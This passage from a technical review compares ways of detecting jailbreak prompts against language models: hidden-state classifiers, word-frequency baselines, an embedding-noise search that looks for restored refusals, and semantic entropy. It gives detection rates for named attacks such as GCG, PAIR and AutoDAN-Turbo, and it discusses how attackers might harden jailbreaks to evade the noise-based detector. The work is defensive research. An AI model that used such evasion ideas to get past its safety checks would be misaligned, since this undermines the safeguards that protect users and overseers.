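In each pattern, aᵣ gives a weight to every prompt, bᵣ to every token position and cᵣ to every coordinate. The pattern's contribution to each entry is the product of its prompt, token position and coordinate weights. Each prompt thus has 20 weights, one from each pattern. A simple classifier learned from labelled examples to recognise jailbreaks using these 20 numbers.

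Kadali and Papalexakis tested eight models and report consistently high F1 scores, which they show only as curves. The two kinds of prompt were already separable in early layers. They take this to mean that the network encodes adversarial intent early in processing the prompt. But early layers mainly represent the words themselves, so the classifier may have been recognising typical jailbreak vocabulary. The method also worked on base models, which have no safety training for a jailbreak to conflict with. This again suggests that the signal comes from the wording.

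Word counts alone can distinguish jailbreaks from other prompts well. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained ordinary text classifiers on about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 other prompts, most of them from a collection of real-world jailbreaks that also seems to be the source of Kadali and Papalexakis's examples. Logistic regression on word frequencies had an AUC of 95.4%, and a BERT model trained for the task had 99.7%. Frequent words in the jailbreaks included "openai", "chatgpt" and "ethical". A hidden-state detector therefore needs to beat a word-frequency classifier on the same prompts before its score is good evidence about the model's inner state.

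Hawkins and colleagues also tested BERT on each type of jailbreak, such as role play, after leaving that type out of the training data. It caught between 92% and 100% of the jailbreaks, depending on the type. The lowest figure was for prompts that give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, the type least like the others. Neither group included optimised attacks such as GCG, so their results apply to jailbreaks that people write in plain language.

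### Sensitivity to small noise

The detector that Lin and colleagues propose is a relative of the ones that change words and watch the prediction. To create a jailbreak, an attacker typically starts from a request that the model refuses and revises it until the model complies. They argue that a successful jailbreak is therefore fragile, and that a slight disturbance can bring back the refusal. The detector searches for one:

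1. Choose the prompt's last token or a random one, and shift its embedding slightly.
2. Let the model answer. If it refuses, flag the prompt as a jailbreak.
3. Otherwise try another shift, first towards a few "anchor" tokens that often worked in earlier searches, then by random amounts.
4. Accept the prompt if no shift produces a refusal within a fixed number of tries.

These are the shares of successful jailbreaks that it caught:

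| Attack | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PAIR | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| RS | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| I-FSJ | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 65% | 68% | 52% |

The detector caught most of the PAIR and I-FSJ attacks that got past the perplexity filter, while flagging only 0% to 2% of the ordinary instructions in two collections. The 100% detection rate for PAIR on LLaMA2 means little, because PAIR had a 0% success rate against that model. GuardReasoner, a language model trained to screen prompts, caught at least as many AutoDAN-Turbo attacks but flagged 24% and 38% of the ordinary instructions in the two collections.

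Lin and colleagues did not measure false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a search could be especially prone to these. If each shift had a 0.1% chance of making the model refuse a harmless prompt, 50 independent shifts would have a 4.9% chance of causing at least one refusal. The measured rates imply that the chance per shift is below 0.1% for everyday instructions. But a model may already be close to refusing a question about medical waste, and a refusal on any one of the 50 shifts would cause a false alarm. The search also takes longest on harmless prompts, because the detector accepts a prompt only after using up every try.

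Lin and colleagues first compared changes to the text with changes to the embeddings, and found the effect of text changes hard to control. Deleting "not", for example, alters a sentence far more than deleting "a", whereas an embedding can be shifted by any amount. The discreteness of text therefore limits attackers, who have to submit real tokens, but a defender who runs the model can change the embeddings directly.

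A defender without access to the embeddings has to work with words instead. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing each shifted embedding with the nearest real tokens. On Vicuna, detection fell from 99% to 87% for GCG and from 100% to 72% for PAIR, but rose from 65% to 75% for AutoDAN-Turbo. These figures are not directly comparable, because the word version tried several replacements for each shift and Lin and colleagues report no false alarm rate for it.

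They explain the fragility by suggesting that safety training blocks most harmful prompts and leaves only small, isolated gaps. This is close to the best explanation for Wang and colleagues' voting detector, and it does not require jailbreaks to lie far from normal language. The gaps seem to have ragged boundaries. As the noise grew stronger, refusals and unchanged answers alternated instead of forming separate bands, which is why the detector has to search.

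Attacks that stop at their first success could make jailbreak prompts seem more fragile than they need to be, just as they left film reviews near the decision boundary. An attacker could keep revising until the jailbreak also survives small shifts. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this by running two attacks against the model and detector together. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna, from 10% to 17% on LLaMA2 and from 29% to 30% on Qwen. The gains were modest, but neither attack used gradients to optimise against the noise search.

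### Disagreement among answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. As *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes it, the software samples several answers, puts those that imply each other into the same cluster C, and computes

SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) log p(C | x), over all clusters

If eight of ten answers refuse and two comply in the same way, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten comply and mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs.

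*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on JailbreakBench. The hypothesis was that a jailbreak should make a model's answers inconsistent because it sets safety training against the instruction to be helpful. Semantic entropy did worse than two simpler measures of consistency, one of which was the variance of the answers' embeddings. Which of the simpler measures did better depended on the model. This is weak evidence because the experiment was one of four attempts to have AI systems carry out research autonomously.

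The example above suggests why the measure might fail. A jailbreak that works every time produces consistent answers, and so does a harmful request that the model always refuses. A jailbreak gets a high score only if it works some of the time. The study lists jailbreaks that always work as a possible weakness, along with difficult but harmless questions, which can also produce inconsistent answers.

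Semantic entropy is computed from a single fixed model, whereas dropout and ensembles compare several plausible versions of a model. Published tests of dropout variance or ensemble disagreement on jailbreak prompts are hard to find, probably in part because training several language models for an ensemble is expensive. A smaller experiment could repeat only the safety training with different random seeds, then check whether the resulting models disagree more often about complying with a jailbreak than about complying with a similar-looking harmless prompt.
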